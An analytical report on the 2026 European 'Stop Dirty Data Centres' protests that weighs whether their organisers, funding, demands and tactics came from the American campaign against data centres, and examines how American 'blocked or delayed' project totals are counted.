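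The organisers could still have had the election in mind. American law sets federal elections for the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, so anyone planning a European protest in the summer could have looked up the date and hoped for useful headlines. But a campaign hoping to use the vote would probably have mentioned it in its call. At least one event, the Berlin picket, had a purely local reason for its date, as it was timed for a data centre's open house.

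### The British days of February 2026

The name and format come from Britain. The charity Global Action Plan called two days of action for Friday 27 and Saturday 28 February under the heading Stop Dirty Data Centres, which was also the hashtag. It wrote that communities challenging hyperscale data centres would take coordinated action for the first time, and it listed local actions to join. The November protests also took place on a Friday and a Saturday under a shared name, with a central list of events and local groups that decided for themselves what to do.

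Twelve organisations supported the February days, according to Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty Data Centres* (2026), the charity's 4 March account. They included residents' associations from Iver Heath in Buckinghamshire and North Ockendon on the eastern edge of London, national groups such as Friends of the Earth and Global Justice Now, the legal campaigners Foxglove, and the London Mining Network. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, was another supporter, so the British campaign had at least one ally working on EU politics.

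Most of the actions were small. Campaigners stood with banners outside the energy ministry on the Friday morning. Residents held a flash mob in Iver. In Potters Bar, north of London, opponents of a data centre planned by Equinix talked to people arriving at the company's consultation event. In North Ockendon, villagers protested against a proposed 600MW data centre, nearly eight times the power of the Amsterdam campus. They expected the council to give them 30 days to read more than 2,700 pages of planning documents. Campaigners in Brick Lane, in east London, visited the old brewery site where they want social housing and a developer wants a data centre. Scottish groups followed with two evening teach-ins in early March.

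The biggest event was probably the March Against the Machines, which brought hundreds of people to the London offices of AI companies on the Saturday. It began outside OpenAI, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* (2026). The marchers wanted the government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and decide how Britain should use the technology. So in February, as later in November, neighbours of building sites protested alongside people who object to AI itself.

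The protesters' common demand was not planned before the American vote. The Ecologist's *Hyperscale data centre protests* (2026) describes the campaign as a call for stronger protection of the climate against the rapid growth of data centres, while the Iver Heath residents' association asked in February for a moratorium on all future hyperscale projects until there had been an informed debate, a public inquiry and a proper way for the people most affected to take part. The association's co-chair, Leigh Tugwood, insisted that its members were not "Hi-Tech NIMBYs". By November, the whole European coalition was making the same demand.

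British campaigners had domestic reasons to be angry. The government was changing the planning system to get data centres approved faster, and it had just admitted a "serious logical error" in approving one in Buckinghamshire without enough environmental protection. Developers were seeking grid connections for about 140 projects that could require 50 gigawatts (GW) in total, more than the whole country's peak demand of 45GW on a recent winter's day. That number alarmed people, although developers often ask for more power than they end up using and some of the projects will never be built.

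Seamus Dunne, who runs the British and Irish business of the data-centre company Digital Realty, told Computer Weekly (*UK to see weekend protests against 'dirty datacentres'*) that some of the protests were really about "not in my backyard", but that companies also had to be good neighbours.

The slogan itself may be slightly older. By January 2026 the NAACP (2026), the American civil-rights organisation, had held a "Stop Dirty Data" meeting and was recommending that communities call for moratoriums when needed. There is no evidence that Global Action Plan took its similar phrase from the United States, and environmental campaigners have called things "dirty" for decades.

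### From Britain to the rest of Europe

Campaigners elsewhere in Europe were organising at the same time, and some had been working across borders for months. AlgorithmWatch's *Summary of Data Centre Polling in Europe, October 2025* (2025) reports a survey for the campaign Beyond Fossil Fuels. Respondents consistently put data centres last when asked which of nine sectors should get energy first in a shortage.

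In March 2026, Extinction Rebellion Belgium's *People's Summit on Dataclouds and Energy* (2026) invited people to a legal protest outside an industry conference in Brussels that the group could not afford to attend. Ende Gelände (2026), a German climate group known for occupying coal mines, announced a workshop in Berlin on 11 April about what similar actions against big technology companies might look like. By May, AlgorithmWatch had published *How to Resist Data Centers*, a practical guide for European communities that learn of a data centre planned near them. On 4 June, campaigners marched outside the South by Southwest festival in London against the Brick Lane project, again under the name "Stop Dirty Data Centres".

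The demand for a Europe-wide pause was in print by 28 July, 14 weeks before the American vote. Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* that the Commission had not shown why Europe needs three times as much capacity or how companies use existing data centres. They wanted a pause on new large data centres until it had. Three of the paper's four authors later helped to organise the November protests in Germany, Spain and Ireland.

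Their evidence is all European. They write that a large data centre in the Netherlands got priority access to the grid, so housing and 50 schools and nurseries could not be built. They say that the French government has announced 63 new data centres that would add 28.6GW of demand, and that the growth of data centres in Marseille has halted the electrification of the port and its ferries. These are campaigners' figures, and the French total assumes that every site is built and runs at full power, but the examples show what the campaigners were thinking about in July. They often mention the United States as the home of the companies that own Europe's cloud computing, but they never mention American protests.

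Italy's first national demonstration followed in Milan on 10 October. The protesters demanded a moratorium on new projects and a national strategy for the industry's growth, according to the Associated Press report carried by KSL. Milan is the capital of Lombardy, where most of Italy's data centres are being built, and activists there complain that construction is moving faster than public consultation and environmental checks. About 40 local committees took part, and these take time to form, so opposition in Italy must have been growing for months before the demonstration.

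### A decade of European disputes

Europeans were fighting data centres long before the US midterm backlash. In 2015 Apple announced an €850 million data centre at Athenry, in the west of Ireland. Allan Daly, an environmental engineer, took the case to the Irish Supreme Court, arguing that too little was known about how renewable energy would power the site, and Apple abandoned the project in 2018. Desmarais reports in *'Do we want fewer emissions or more Netflix?'* (October 2024) that Patrick Brodie, who studies the environmental politics of digital infrastructure at University College Dublin, dates the activism from that dispute.

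Opponents won their clearest victory in the Netherlands. *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) describes how Meta proposed a 200MW data centre in February 2021 on farmland outside Zeewolde, a town of about 22,000 people. Local officials had negotiated for two years without telling residents which company was involved. Opponents put up posters, collected signatures and occupied the council building with banners reading "We want Greta, not Meta". The council still approved the project in December 2021.

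The opponents then won almost everything else. The government paused new hyperscale projects, and a local party that opposed the data centre won a majority on the council. The Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and by July 2022 the company had dropped the project. The national rules that followed limit data centres of more than 70MW to two designated sites. That threshold probably explains the argument about Microsoft's 78MW campus in Amsterdam, which would exceed the limit if it counted as one data centre instead of three.

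In Ireland, the grid operator stopped issuing new connections around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts. The group Not Here Not Anywhere had been protesting and petitioning, and LSE Blogs credits it with a "partial victory" when the regulator limited data centres in the region. Rogers and colleagues are more sceptical, pointing out that nobody had voted for the pause, so there was no political victory to defend when it lapsed in December 2025. Three environmental groups are now suing to overturn the rules that replaced it. The sceptical account is more convincing because the risk of blackouts was reason enough for the operator to act, but the protests may have made the decision easier.

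Irish campaigners also tried to turn data centres into an election issue two years before the American midterms. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *This Halloween meet one of the biggest climate villains* (2024) states this aim explicitly, ahead of that autumn's general election. Three weeks later the group demonstrated at an industry conference in Dublin and asked every party and candidate to support a moratorium on new connections, as it reported in *Climate Campaigners call on next Government to ban new Data Centres*. It did not get the moratorium. The group also held a telephone day of action against a bill that would let large users build private power lines, and wrote a *Data Centre Day of Action Phonebank Toolkit* for it. Campaigners commonly use this format, and the Irish did not need to learn it from anyone.

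Campaigns in Spain and France achieved less. Aurora Gómez Delgado's group Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("Your Cloud Dries My River") campaigned against a Meta data centre in Talavera de la Reina, west of Madrid. By October 2024 Gómez was calling for a national moratorium and was in touch with activists in Marseille and Latin America. The Marseille activists had spent six months investigating the city's data centres, and said the city could power either five data centres or an electric bus network. In Paris, local groups lost a court challenge to a project by the American company CyrusOne. They had argued that the developer split the project into stages to avoid a full environmental assessment.

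Some governments had begun to restrict or scrutinise data centres by the autumn of 2026. The Stop Dirty Data Centres edition of The Counterbalance, a newsletter from one of the groups taking part in the November protests, mentions a Spanish decree on tighter oversight of data centres and Danish emergency measures that put them last in the queue for grid connections. Finland had opened an investigation into possible environmental damage at a Google site.

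None of this was a single European movement. Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at King's College London, told Desmarais in 2024 that he did not see these local successes building wider momentum, because more projects were going up and more governments were welcoming them. A new coalition appeared two years later, but most of its members predated it.

### What European governments were doing

In April 2025, about 19 months before the midterms, the European Commission set a goal in its AI Continent Action Plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity to at least 27GW. That would still be well below what the United States already has. The goal still stands but is not a law, so the Commission needs other measures to reach it.

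One of these is money. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) explains that the Commission invited bids on 30 July for at least seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing sites for AI. The EU and national governments would put in up to €10 billion, hoping to attract another €20 billion from private investors.

The more controversial measure is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2026. It would require every member state to set up what the Commission calls "acceleration zones", which have the 12-month limit on permits. SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinational companies, claims in *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* that developers in these zones would bypass environmental assessments and public consultation. "Bypass" may be too strong, since Turki's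 earlier reporting describes assessments being sped up, not abolished. But residents have less power when they have a year or less, rather than three years, to find out about a project, read the documents and object.

SOMO's better objection is that the law might defeat its own purpose, which the Commission says is to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology companies. The Commission acknowledges that non-European cloud providers are driving the growth of data centres in the EU, and nothing in the proposal keeps those companies out of the zones. Even a data centre with a European owner may rent most of its space to them. SOMO also reports that the Commission thinks electricity prices might rise, and that most of the public authorities, campaign groups and citizens who answered the Commission's consultation did not support the zones. People who answer such consultations are rarely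 typical of the public, but these answers show that organised opposition existed before the proposal was published.

In early November the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet agreed on a text, which they must do before the Act can become law.

Germany had its own dispute, over the government's plan to relax the Energy Efficiency Act, which contains sustainability rules for data centres. Over the summer AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin digital-rights group, collected more than 160,000 signatures against the plan, Turki reports. Politicians from the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left accepted the petition, but the conservative CDU/CSU declined to. Julian Bothe of AlgorithmWatch said the conservatives wanted to weaken the rules even further than the government's draft did. By 4 November more than 20,000 people had also emailed energy committee members from the two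 governing parties. Parliament had not yet voted by then, but was due to do so before the end of the month.

Those 160,000 signatures far outnumber the roughly 5,500 people who can be counted at the November protests across Europe. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, but many Germans had still taken a position on data centres months before Americans voted.

The EU's plans cannot explain all of the protests. Britain is outside the EU, and its campaigners were reacting to their own government's planning reforms. In Ireland, data centres already used a high share of the country's electricity before the Commission set any target. But in each of these countries, the government wanted more data centres, and residents objected to living next to them or paying for them.

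### What the dates leave open

The American result cannot have caused the coalition to form, choose its weekend or demand a moratorium. If the Republicans had kept both houses of Congress on 3 November, the march in Dublin four days later would still have happened.

The dates are much weaker evidence about the influence of the American movement, which also began before election day. Americans had been blocking and delaying data centres since at least early 2025, and Europeans knew about it. Dröge (2026), a leading Green in the German parliament, used the United States as a warning that uncontrolled construction leads to serious social conflict in *Souverän gegen Big Tech*, a strategy paper of 27 August. Rogers and colleagues wrote in July that the American movement had grown with remarkable speed and that the fight was spreading well beyond the United States. A European who joined a local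 campaign that summer could easily have got the idea from American news.

European activism could also have influenced the American backlash, or the influence could have come from somewhere else. In 2024, Lehuedé told Desmarais that the activists were mostly in Europe and Latin America.

Two of the organisers did not credit the Americans when they had a good opportunity to. On 5 November, with the election result known, Jahangir told them that momentum in Europe had been slow compared with the United States, and asked whether it had been hard to mobilise people. Gómez replied that her group had been travelling around small Spanish towns for four years, and compared the work to sowing seeds and waiting for the right moment. Rosi Leonard of Friends of the Earth Ireland talked about electricity bills, a planned gas terminal, and a rush of new Irish projects over the past year and a half. Organisers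 have an incentive to present a movement as home-grown, so these answers do not settle the matter, but they fit the record of what the groups had been doing since 2024.

The result may also have brought more people onto the streets, or more journalists to cover them. The planning dates cannot show whether it did, because any such effect would have come in the three or four days between the vote and the protests, long after the planning was done. The Counterbalance linked the two events in its edition of 6 November, saying that the days of action came "on the heels of" the midterms.

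## Do the American and European campaigns share organisers or money?

No organiser is documented as having worked on both campaigns. The European coalition has its own coordinator, and at least one of the groups involved was demanding a moratorium before American groups took that demand to Congress. But some Europeans have met American opponents of data centres, and many more have read about them. Money is harder to trace, because at least one American fund pays for campaigns against data centres and is getting requests from other continents.

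### Who runs Stop Dirty Data Centres?

Owen Espley coordinates the coalition from Global Action Plan, the charity that called the British protests in February. Espley told Jahangir of "playing a role" in the coordination while also working as the charity's community campaigns manager, so other people probably share the work. They may include the two other organisers in that interview, Rosi Leonard, who leads Friends of the Earth Ireland's campaign on data centres, and Aurora Gómez, whose group helps to coordinate the moratorium campaign in Spain.

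The coalition's name came from the charity Global Action Plan, and Gómez and three co-authors had published the case for a Europe-wide moratorium in July. The charity and those four authors are therefore the most likely founders.

The coalition grew fast. On 14 October, 20 days before the American vote, Climática's *David suma fuerzas frente a Goliat* (2026), an article on a Spanish climate-news site, reported that more than 40 groups in eight countries were preparing protests for 6 and 7 November to demand a moratorium. The article is a week older than the archived copy of the coalition's website. By 5 November, Espley counted 103 groups in 16 countries. Turki had reported more than 100 groups on the evening of 4 November, so almost all of them must have joined before anyone knew the American result. They could still have been following the American campaign when they decided to join.

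The coalition supplies a slogan, a date, a demand and a folder of campaign materials, and local groups seem to decide the rest. Climática's list of planned events includes demonstrations, book launches and bicycle rides. Espley told Jahangir that groups in very different national situations had all called for a moratorium, but did not explain how they agreed on it. This loose structure helps to explain how a coalition committed to non-violence became best known for the Amsterdam occupation. It also means an outsider who won over the coordinators would have had little control over what happened in Amsterdam or Helsinki.

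The coalition's member charities contribute staff time, including Espley's and Leonard's. This does not establish who funds those charities or whether any foundation supports the coalition directly.

### From Greenpeace to the radical left

The large environmental organisations bring supporters and petitions. Friends of the Earth in England, Wales and Northern Ireland backed the February protests. By 13 October it had a petition online, *Stop data centres draining our precious resources*, asking the British government to pause new data centres until there is a plan for how many the country needs, with clear limits on their energy and water use. Greenpeace International demands a freeze on "new mega data centres" in *Break Free from Big Tech*, which uses a picture stored in a folder for October 2026.

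Greenpeace UK's similar petition, *World leaders*, mentions a "huge backlash around the world". The file name of its picture contains a number that, if read as a computer timestamp, gives the evening of 4 November, the day after the American vote. The timing could mean that the American result prompted the petition. But the upcoming days of action were reason enough to launch one, and Greenpeace International had started work on the subject in October.

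Other groups bring legal or technical knowledge. The legal campaigners Foxglove launched a court challenge with Global Action Plan shortly before the February protests, according to Sustainability Online's *UK activist groups to protest against data centre expansion*. Michelle Thorne, a co-author of the July paper, helped to organise the Berlin protest. She is director of strategy at the Green Web Foundation, which works on the environmental effects of the internet. Turki also names Max Schulze of the Dutch group Leitmotiv as one of the coalition's organisers.

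Residents' groups, such as the association in Iver Heath near London and the people collecting signatures in Piaseczno, are usually fighting one building or a cluster of them. They matter to the larger organisations because politicians can't easily dismiss them. Leonard called such people "very credible local voices" and said Irish communities near proposed sites had become much better organised over the past year.

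The radical left wants much more than better planning rules. Geef Tegengas, which called the Amsterdam action, opposes fossil fuels, the extraction of raw materials and militarisation. But it also argues, more practically, that the Microsoft site will delay the building of 30,000 homes. The Berlin protest's spokesperson came from Interventionistische Linke, a German radical-left network. Sarah Chander of the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice told Climática that data centres were a fundamental part of Europe's militarisation strategy, and called for a movement against "infrastructures of war".

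This mix differs from the American one. Rogers and colleagues describe American conservatives and progressives making the same case at the same council meeting. The European coalition includes many residents with no obvious party allegiance, but its best-known organisations are environmental, digital-rights or left-wing groups. An American organiser used to working with rural Republicans would probably have found some of the Amsterdam slogans unhelpful.

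### Organisations with branches on both continents

Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace are the most obvious connection, because they have supported a pause on data centres on both sides of the Atlantic. In 2025 more than 230 organisations backed a letter to Congress from the American environmental group Food & Water Watch calling for a national moratorium, according to the group's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026). C3 NewsMag's *Coalition of 200+ Green Groups Calls for Moratorium on Data Centers* lists Friends of the Earth U.S. and Greenpeace USA among the groups behind the letter.

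Friends of the Earth is a federation whose national members run their own campaigns, so the shared name does not show that the American and European members planned anything together. The Irish member was already calling for a moratorium in 2024, before the American letter. If the demand did spread within the federation, it could as easily have spread from Europe to the United States.

Coordination inside Greenpeace is more plausible. The international and British offices ask for the same freeze in nearly the same words, so one probably copied the other's text or both worked from a common brief. Greenpeace USA's support for a letter to Congress the year before is a much weaker link, because the letter was a domestic project that groups joined by giving their American state or registering as a national organisation.

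In June 2026 Food & Water Watch announced the Stop Data Centers Coalition, which supports local organising, shares information and presses for a national halt. By late July, more than 500 organisations from 47 states had joined, according to Rogers and colleagues. The European coalition has a very similar name and role, but it was probably not a copy, because British campaigners had been using "Stop Dirty Data Centres" since February, four months before the American launch.

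The London march of 28 February is another possible link. According to Rogers and colleagues, its organisers were Pull the Plug, which also supported Global Action Plan's two days of protest, and Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Pause AI has a sister organisation in the United States. The two are very likely in contact, but their contact would be about AI in general, and there is no evidence that the American group had a role in the European protests against data centres.

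### Meetings, visits and guides

The earliest documented meeting between campaigners from the two continents took place in September 2022. Lehuedé's *Big Tech's New Headache* describes environmental activists and researchers from Europe and the Americas discussing what local groups opposing data centres wanted and what stood in their way. The University of Cambridge hosted the meeting, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, paid for it. "The Americas" may have meant mainly Latin America. Chile was a leading example for the researchers, and Gómez was in touch with Latin American activists by 2024.

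An American campaigner against data centres met a European politician in May 2026. Louise Schlossberg, the spokesperson of a local coalition in Prince William County, Virginia, met Geese, a German Green member of the European Parliament (Geese 2026). Schlossberg had suggested meeting at the Manassas battlefield, near where developers want to build. Geese was one of nine members of the Parliament on a trip about AI organised by the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation that promotes transatlantic cooperation. The visit gave Geese a vivid example to take back to Europe, but it did not connect Schlossberg's coalition with Espley's.

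Organisers are more likely to have met online. The Maybe, a media studio and collective that challenges the power of technology companies, published an open invitation, *Data Center Research and Resistance Network Meet-up #2*, to a video call about the "growing global response" to data centres. Americans and Europeans could both have joined, but the invitation does not show who did, so this contact is only plausible.

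Danish campaigners tried to build their own network. The hacker festival BornHack advertised a 2026 workshop on resisting data centres for "European and international" activists, hackers, local politicians and journalists. In BornHack's *Datacenterkritisk Arbejdsgruppe*, a citizens' group involved in the effort, which is fighting a hyperscale project in Holbæk, gives rare explicit credit to the United States. It asks the Danish parliament for a national moratorium "as seen for example in some US states". This is good evidence that American moratoriums encouraged the group, but it could have learned about them without speaking to an American.

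The article by Rogers and colleagues, which ends with practical advice on fighting a data centre, was a transatlantic collaboration. Cathy Rogers works for Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest, and Philip Eubanks runs the Climate Emergency Fund, an American organisation that funds disruptive, non-violent climate protest. People close to both movements were therefore working together by July, though none of the article's three authors is a known organiser of the November protests.

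There is no documented case of Americans speaking at the European events or training people for them, or of Europeans using American toolkits, though all three are possible. Europeans had their own material to work from, including the coalition's folder and AlgorithmWatch's guide for local communities.

### Climate Emergency Fund grants and the question of foreign steering

The Climate Emergency Fund is the best candidate for a shared funder. Rogers and colleagues, whose article also appeals for more such grants, report that more than a third of the fund's 2026 grants have gone to groups organising around data centres and AI, and that requests for money are arriving from four continents. Europe is very probably one of them. A shared funder is therefore plausible, but the article names no European recipient.

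European foundations are also interested. The European AI Fund's *Funders' briefing* tells potential donors that investors are expected to put another €176 billion into European data centres over five years, often in the poorest neighbourhoods. The briefing shows that somebody was trying to raise money for this work in Europe, but not that any money reached Stop Dirty Data Centres.

Neither the Fund's grants nor Geese's trip is enough to show that Americans steer the European protests. A grant would be evidence of steering if it went to the coalition or a leading member before mid-October, when the dates and demand were already public, and if the donor had some say over the dates or the demand. The Fund says it stays "close to the communities doing the work", so it might well influence the groups it pays. Even then, it would be hard to attribute 40 Italian committees or four years of visits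 to Spanish villages to a foreign donor.

The European campaigners have their own complaint about foreign control, directed at the companies. Lou Welgryn of the French group Data for Good told Climática that non-European operators run 91% of the data centres in France, so a building programme promoted as a way to make the country more independent does the reverse. Thorne told Turki that data centres were "locking in dependency on US tech power". Having an American donor would be embarrassing for campaigners who argue this way, but it would not disprove their claims about who owns the data centres.

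### Personal contacts or the news?

*The Cross-National Diffusion of Movement Ideas*, a 1993 paper by the sociologists Doug McAdam and Dieter Rucht, examines how activists in one country adopt ideas from activists in another. It distinguishes direct personal ties from channels between strangers, such as newspapers and television. In its model, personal ties first encourage activists to identify with a movement abroad and see its situation as similar to their own. After that, they get most of their information through the media. The paper's example is the influence of the American New Left, the student and protest movement of the 1960s, on its German counterpart.

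The second stage fits the evidence on data centres well, because any European who followed the news could learn what the Americans had done. Two days before the Berlin protest, Turki told readers that American groups had blocked or delayed projects worth more than $300 billion since the start of 2025, a figure from the research project Data Center Watch. Euronews published its story connecting the midterms with the European protests on 5 November and ran versions of it in 13 languages.

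Personal ties are much harder to find. The documented ones connect a politician with a campaigner, or researchers with activists, and the clearest early links are with Latin America. American and European organisers may have exchanged private messages that nobody has published. But the Europeans may have needed personal ties less than the German students did, because the same few companies build data centres on both continents. A Dutch opponent of Microsoft can see the resemblance to American disputes without knowing anyone involved in them.

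Wood, in *Direct Action, Deliberation, and Diffusion*, studied how tactics spread from the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. They spread widely over the following months but not everywhere, and Wood argues that much depended on whether local activists could discuss the tactics, judge them and try them out. The Berlin conference gave German groups a chance to do that. But it took place on the second of the two days of action, so whatever people learned there could only affect later protests.

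Wood describes a process that takes months, but the European organisers had three days between the American vote and their first protests. If the American movement influenced them through the media, it almost certainly did so through the news of 2025 and the summer of 2026, when they were still deciding what to demand. Part of the resemblance also has a simpler explanation, which is that technology companies were building data centres across Europe and the United States at the same time. *The Dimensions of Diffusion*, an overview of research on how movements spread, notes that influence from one place to another helps to explain why protests come in waves. But a wave can also start because people in many places face the same thing at once.

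Coverage after the weekend could still affect what European campaigners do next. The introduction to El Salto's *Rebelión ciudadana en varios países de Europa* (2026), published on 9 November, described both the protests in 15 countries and the Democratic victories and local votes that were slowing investors' plans in the United States. A Spaniard who joins a campaign after reading it may well have both in mind.

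## Did Europeans borrow their tactics and arguments from the United States?

Americans held their first nationwide protest against data centres on Saturday 18 July 2026, almost 16 weeks before the European days of action. Reuters reported 142 protests in 42 states (*Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states*, 2026). Thirty days earlier, the organisers had told the news site Axios about rallies in at least 13 places in five states (*Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, 2026), so the programme had grown roughly tenfold.

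Humans First, the group that coordinated the day, is conservative and wants an "America First AI policy". One of its founders used to be a leader of the Tea Party, the right-wing movement against taxes and government overreach that began in 2009, and compares the opposition to data centres to that movement. European left-wing groups could have copied the format of the July protests, but they are unlikely to have copied the politics.

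### How Americans fight a data centre

Most American opposition is much more local. Groups usually form around a single project, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers the period up to March 2025. They write letters to officials and speak at government meetings, because local authorities decide most permits. Larger organisations, such as local chapters of the environmental group Sierra Club, can also pay for lobbyists and lawyers. In Prince William County, Virginia, activists filed at least three lawsuits against the Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion project near historic sites. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, and the plaintiffs appealed.

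Voters have removed officials too. In June 2023, residents of Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled the project the next month. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every council member who had supported an Amazon project.

Local moratoriums spread widely in 2026. In its advertisement for an August workshop, *You Passed a Data Center Moratorium; Now What?!*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, wrote of "hundreds of communities" that had passed or were considering one. Their lengths vary a lot (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Harpersville, Alabama, chose six months, Superior, Wisconsin, a year, and Santa Fe County, New Mexico, 18 months, while the moratorium in Independence County, Arkansas, runs through 2031. Neither Harpersville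 nor Independence County had a data centre proposal to block. New York's governor has launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban earlier in the year.

### What "blocked or delayed" includes

The figures that Europeans quote about American successes come from Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, notes that 10a Labs works for AI companies and other American technology firms, and that the project combines AI tools with human analysts. The researchers use local news, government filings, petitions and social media. Data Center Watch sells detailed versions of its reports, so it has some commercial interest in the subject seeming important.

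Turki repeated the claim that opponents have blocked or delayed more than $300 billion of data centre projects since the start of 2025. The total passes $300 billion only if it includes the second quarter of 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* puts the total for 2025 at $156 billion in one place and $152 billion in another. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* update counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. With the higher 2025 figure, the sum is $286 billion. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports another 45 projects, worth $68 billion, for the second quarter, which brings the sum to $354 billion. The quarterly totals might overlap, since a project delayed in the spring may still be in dispute in the summer.

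Data Center Watch counts a project as "blocked" if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to local opposition. It counts a project as "delayed" if a lawsuit, a longer review, a temporary refusal or strong opposition upsets the timetable while the developer is still seeking approval. A blocked project that its developer revives is reclassified as delayed. If the same company instead proposes something similar nearby, that counts as a new project and the old one stays blocked. Data Center Watch warns that grid capacity, tax incentives and the market also affect timetables, so opposition should not be treated as the only cause.

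These rules greatly affect the totals. The first report lists six blocked projects worth about $18 billion, but a single project by the developer Tract accounts for $14 billion of that, or nearly four-fifths. Tract withdrew it from a site in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, in May 2024, after residents objected to its height, noise and use of local resources. That August, Tract announced a similar project in the Buckeye area, this time with the mayor's support.

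Moratoriums stopped none of the six projects. Four developers withdrew, the city of Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centres from its zoning rules, and Cascade Locks cancelled its project after the recall. Moratoriums have become much more common since then, but the later totals still include withdrawals, lawsuits and slow reviews. Turki wrote that Americans had used moratoriums to block projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which wrongly credits moratoriums with the whole sum. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) makes a similar mistake by dropping the word "delayed" from its headline.

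### Project Blue in Tucson

A dispute in Arizona shows how American campaigners win and how long a win can last. In June 2025 Pima County agreed to sell 290 acres on the edge of Tucson to the developer Beale Infrastructure for a data-centre campus called Project Blue. According to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* information page, the sale depended on the city annexing the land. Annexation would also have given the campus access to city water. Amazon's cloud business was the planned operator.

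Residents formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition. They objected to the campus's water use in a desert city and to the secrecy around the deal, which started a debate about officials' use of non-disclosure agreements. They also worried about electricity bills, because the local utility had already asked for a 14% rate rise that year. The developers promised to pay for conservation and new supplies that would more than replace the water they used.

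On 6 August 2025 the council voted unanimously to end the negotiations. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson city council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) describes opponents jumping to their feet and cheering as the company's representatives left the room. Councillor Paul Cunningham said there had been no way to guarantee that households would not pay for some of the power supply.

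The day before the vote, Councillor Nikki Lee wrote that Beale, the developer, had told her it would build in the region whatever the council decided (Tucson Spotlight, *Project Blue not dead yet, Tucson officials warn*). Beale kept the same land, which the county had already rezoned, and went ahead under county jurisdiction. It replaced water cooling with a closed-loop air system so that it no longer needed city water. It said the annexation condition had existed to protect the buyer, who had waived it.

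By December the project was close to final approval, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Opponents travelled to Phoenix for a hearing of the state's utility regulator, which voted four to one to approve the power supply. Amazon had withdrawn after the cooling system changed, and Beale was looking for another customer.

A year later, Beale has cleared the site and wells are in place, with permits to pump about 31 million gallons of groundwater a year. Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, reports that the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028. Beale had hoped to start operating in 2027. The dispute has moved on to new proposals in Marana, Sahuarita and Cochise County.

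The campaign got the cooling system changed, drove away a famous customer and probably delayed the developer by about a year, but it did not stop the data centre. Under Data Center Watch's definitions, Project Blue would have been "blocked" in August 2025 and "delayed" by December, and its full value would count towards the headline total either way.

### Which tactics are American?

Nearly every tactic in the European campaign was used in Europe or Asia before Europeans could have borrowed it from Americans. The table compares early examples from both sides, though there may be earlier ones.

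| Tactic | United States | Europe and elsewhere | Likely to come from the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Widespread local use in 2026 | Singapore, 2019; Dublin area, 2021; Netherlands, 2022 | No, though American examples encouraged some Europeans |
| Petition | At least 23 online since 2022 | Zeewolde, Netherlands, 2021 | No |
| Planning objection | Goodyear and Buckeye, 2024 | Athenry, Ireland, after 2015 | No |
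| Lawsuit | Prince William County, 2024 | Athenry, before 2018 | No |
| Coordinated protest days | 18 July 2026 | Britain, 27–28 February 2026 | Not the format, possibly the scale |
| Occupation | Not among the methods Data Center Watch describes | Zeewolde council building, 2021 | No |
| Voting out supporters | Cascade Locks, 2023 | Zeewolde, 2022 | No, and the national version has not crossed |

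Singapore is the clearest precedent for a nationwide moratorium. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 under conditions that let it be more selective. Turki's article presents Singapore's pause alongside the American ones, so even readers who first learned of moratoriums there would have seen both Asian and American examples.

Chile may have mattered more to Spanish campaigners than the United States did. LSE Blogs groups Chile with Ireland and the Netherlands as places where local campaigns made the effects of data centres visible, and Chilean activists blocked a Google data centre over fears of drought. Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at King's College London, said in Euronews' *Meet the European data centre activists taking on Big Tech* (2024) that in hubs such as Chile and Uruguay the dispute was always about water. The Spanish group Tu Nube Seca Mi Río already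 had Latin American contacts and clearly has much in common with such campaigns.

Data Center Watch found 142 American groups in its first survey, for which research began in May 2024, and 843 by the second quarter of 2026. Lehuedé's view that Europe and Latin America had most of the groups may therefore not have been right even in 2024. TechSpot quotes a comment that the US "has generally been at the forefront" of a phenomenon that is becoming global. That is true of size, but several of the European disputes are older.

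The British days of action in February came 20 weeks before the American one in July. The July protests could still have made a bigger event seem possible, since Europeans then moved from two days in one country to two days across a continent. The July paper arguing for a Europe-wide moratorium appeared ten days after the American protests, but it probably took longer than that to prepare.

Petitions are too common for anyone to need a foreign model, and the American and European ones had different targets. The largest American petition that Data Center Watch found in the second quarter of 2026 drew more than 500,000 signatures against a single project in Tennessee. The German petition, with 160,000 signatures, opposed a change in national law. In May, the campaigning organisation WeMove Europe (2026) petitioned decision-makers in Brussels to allow new data centres only if renewable energy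 could power them, a much milder demand than the moratorium the coalition called for in November.

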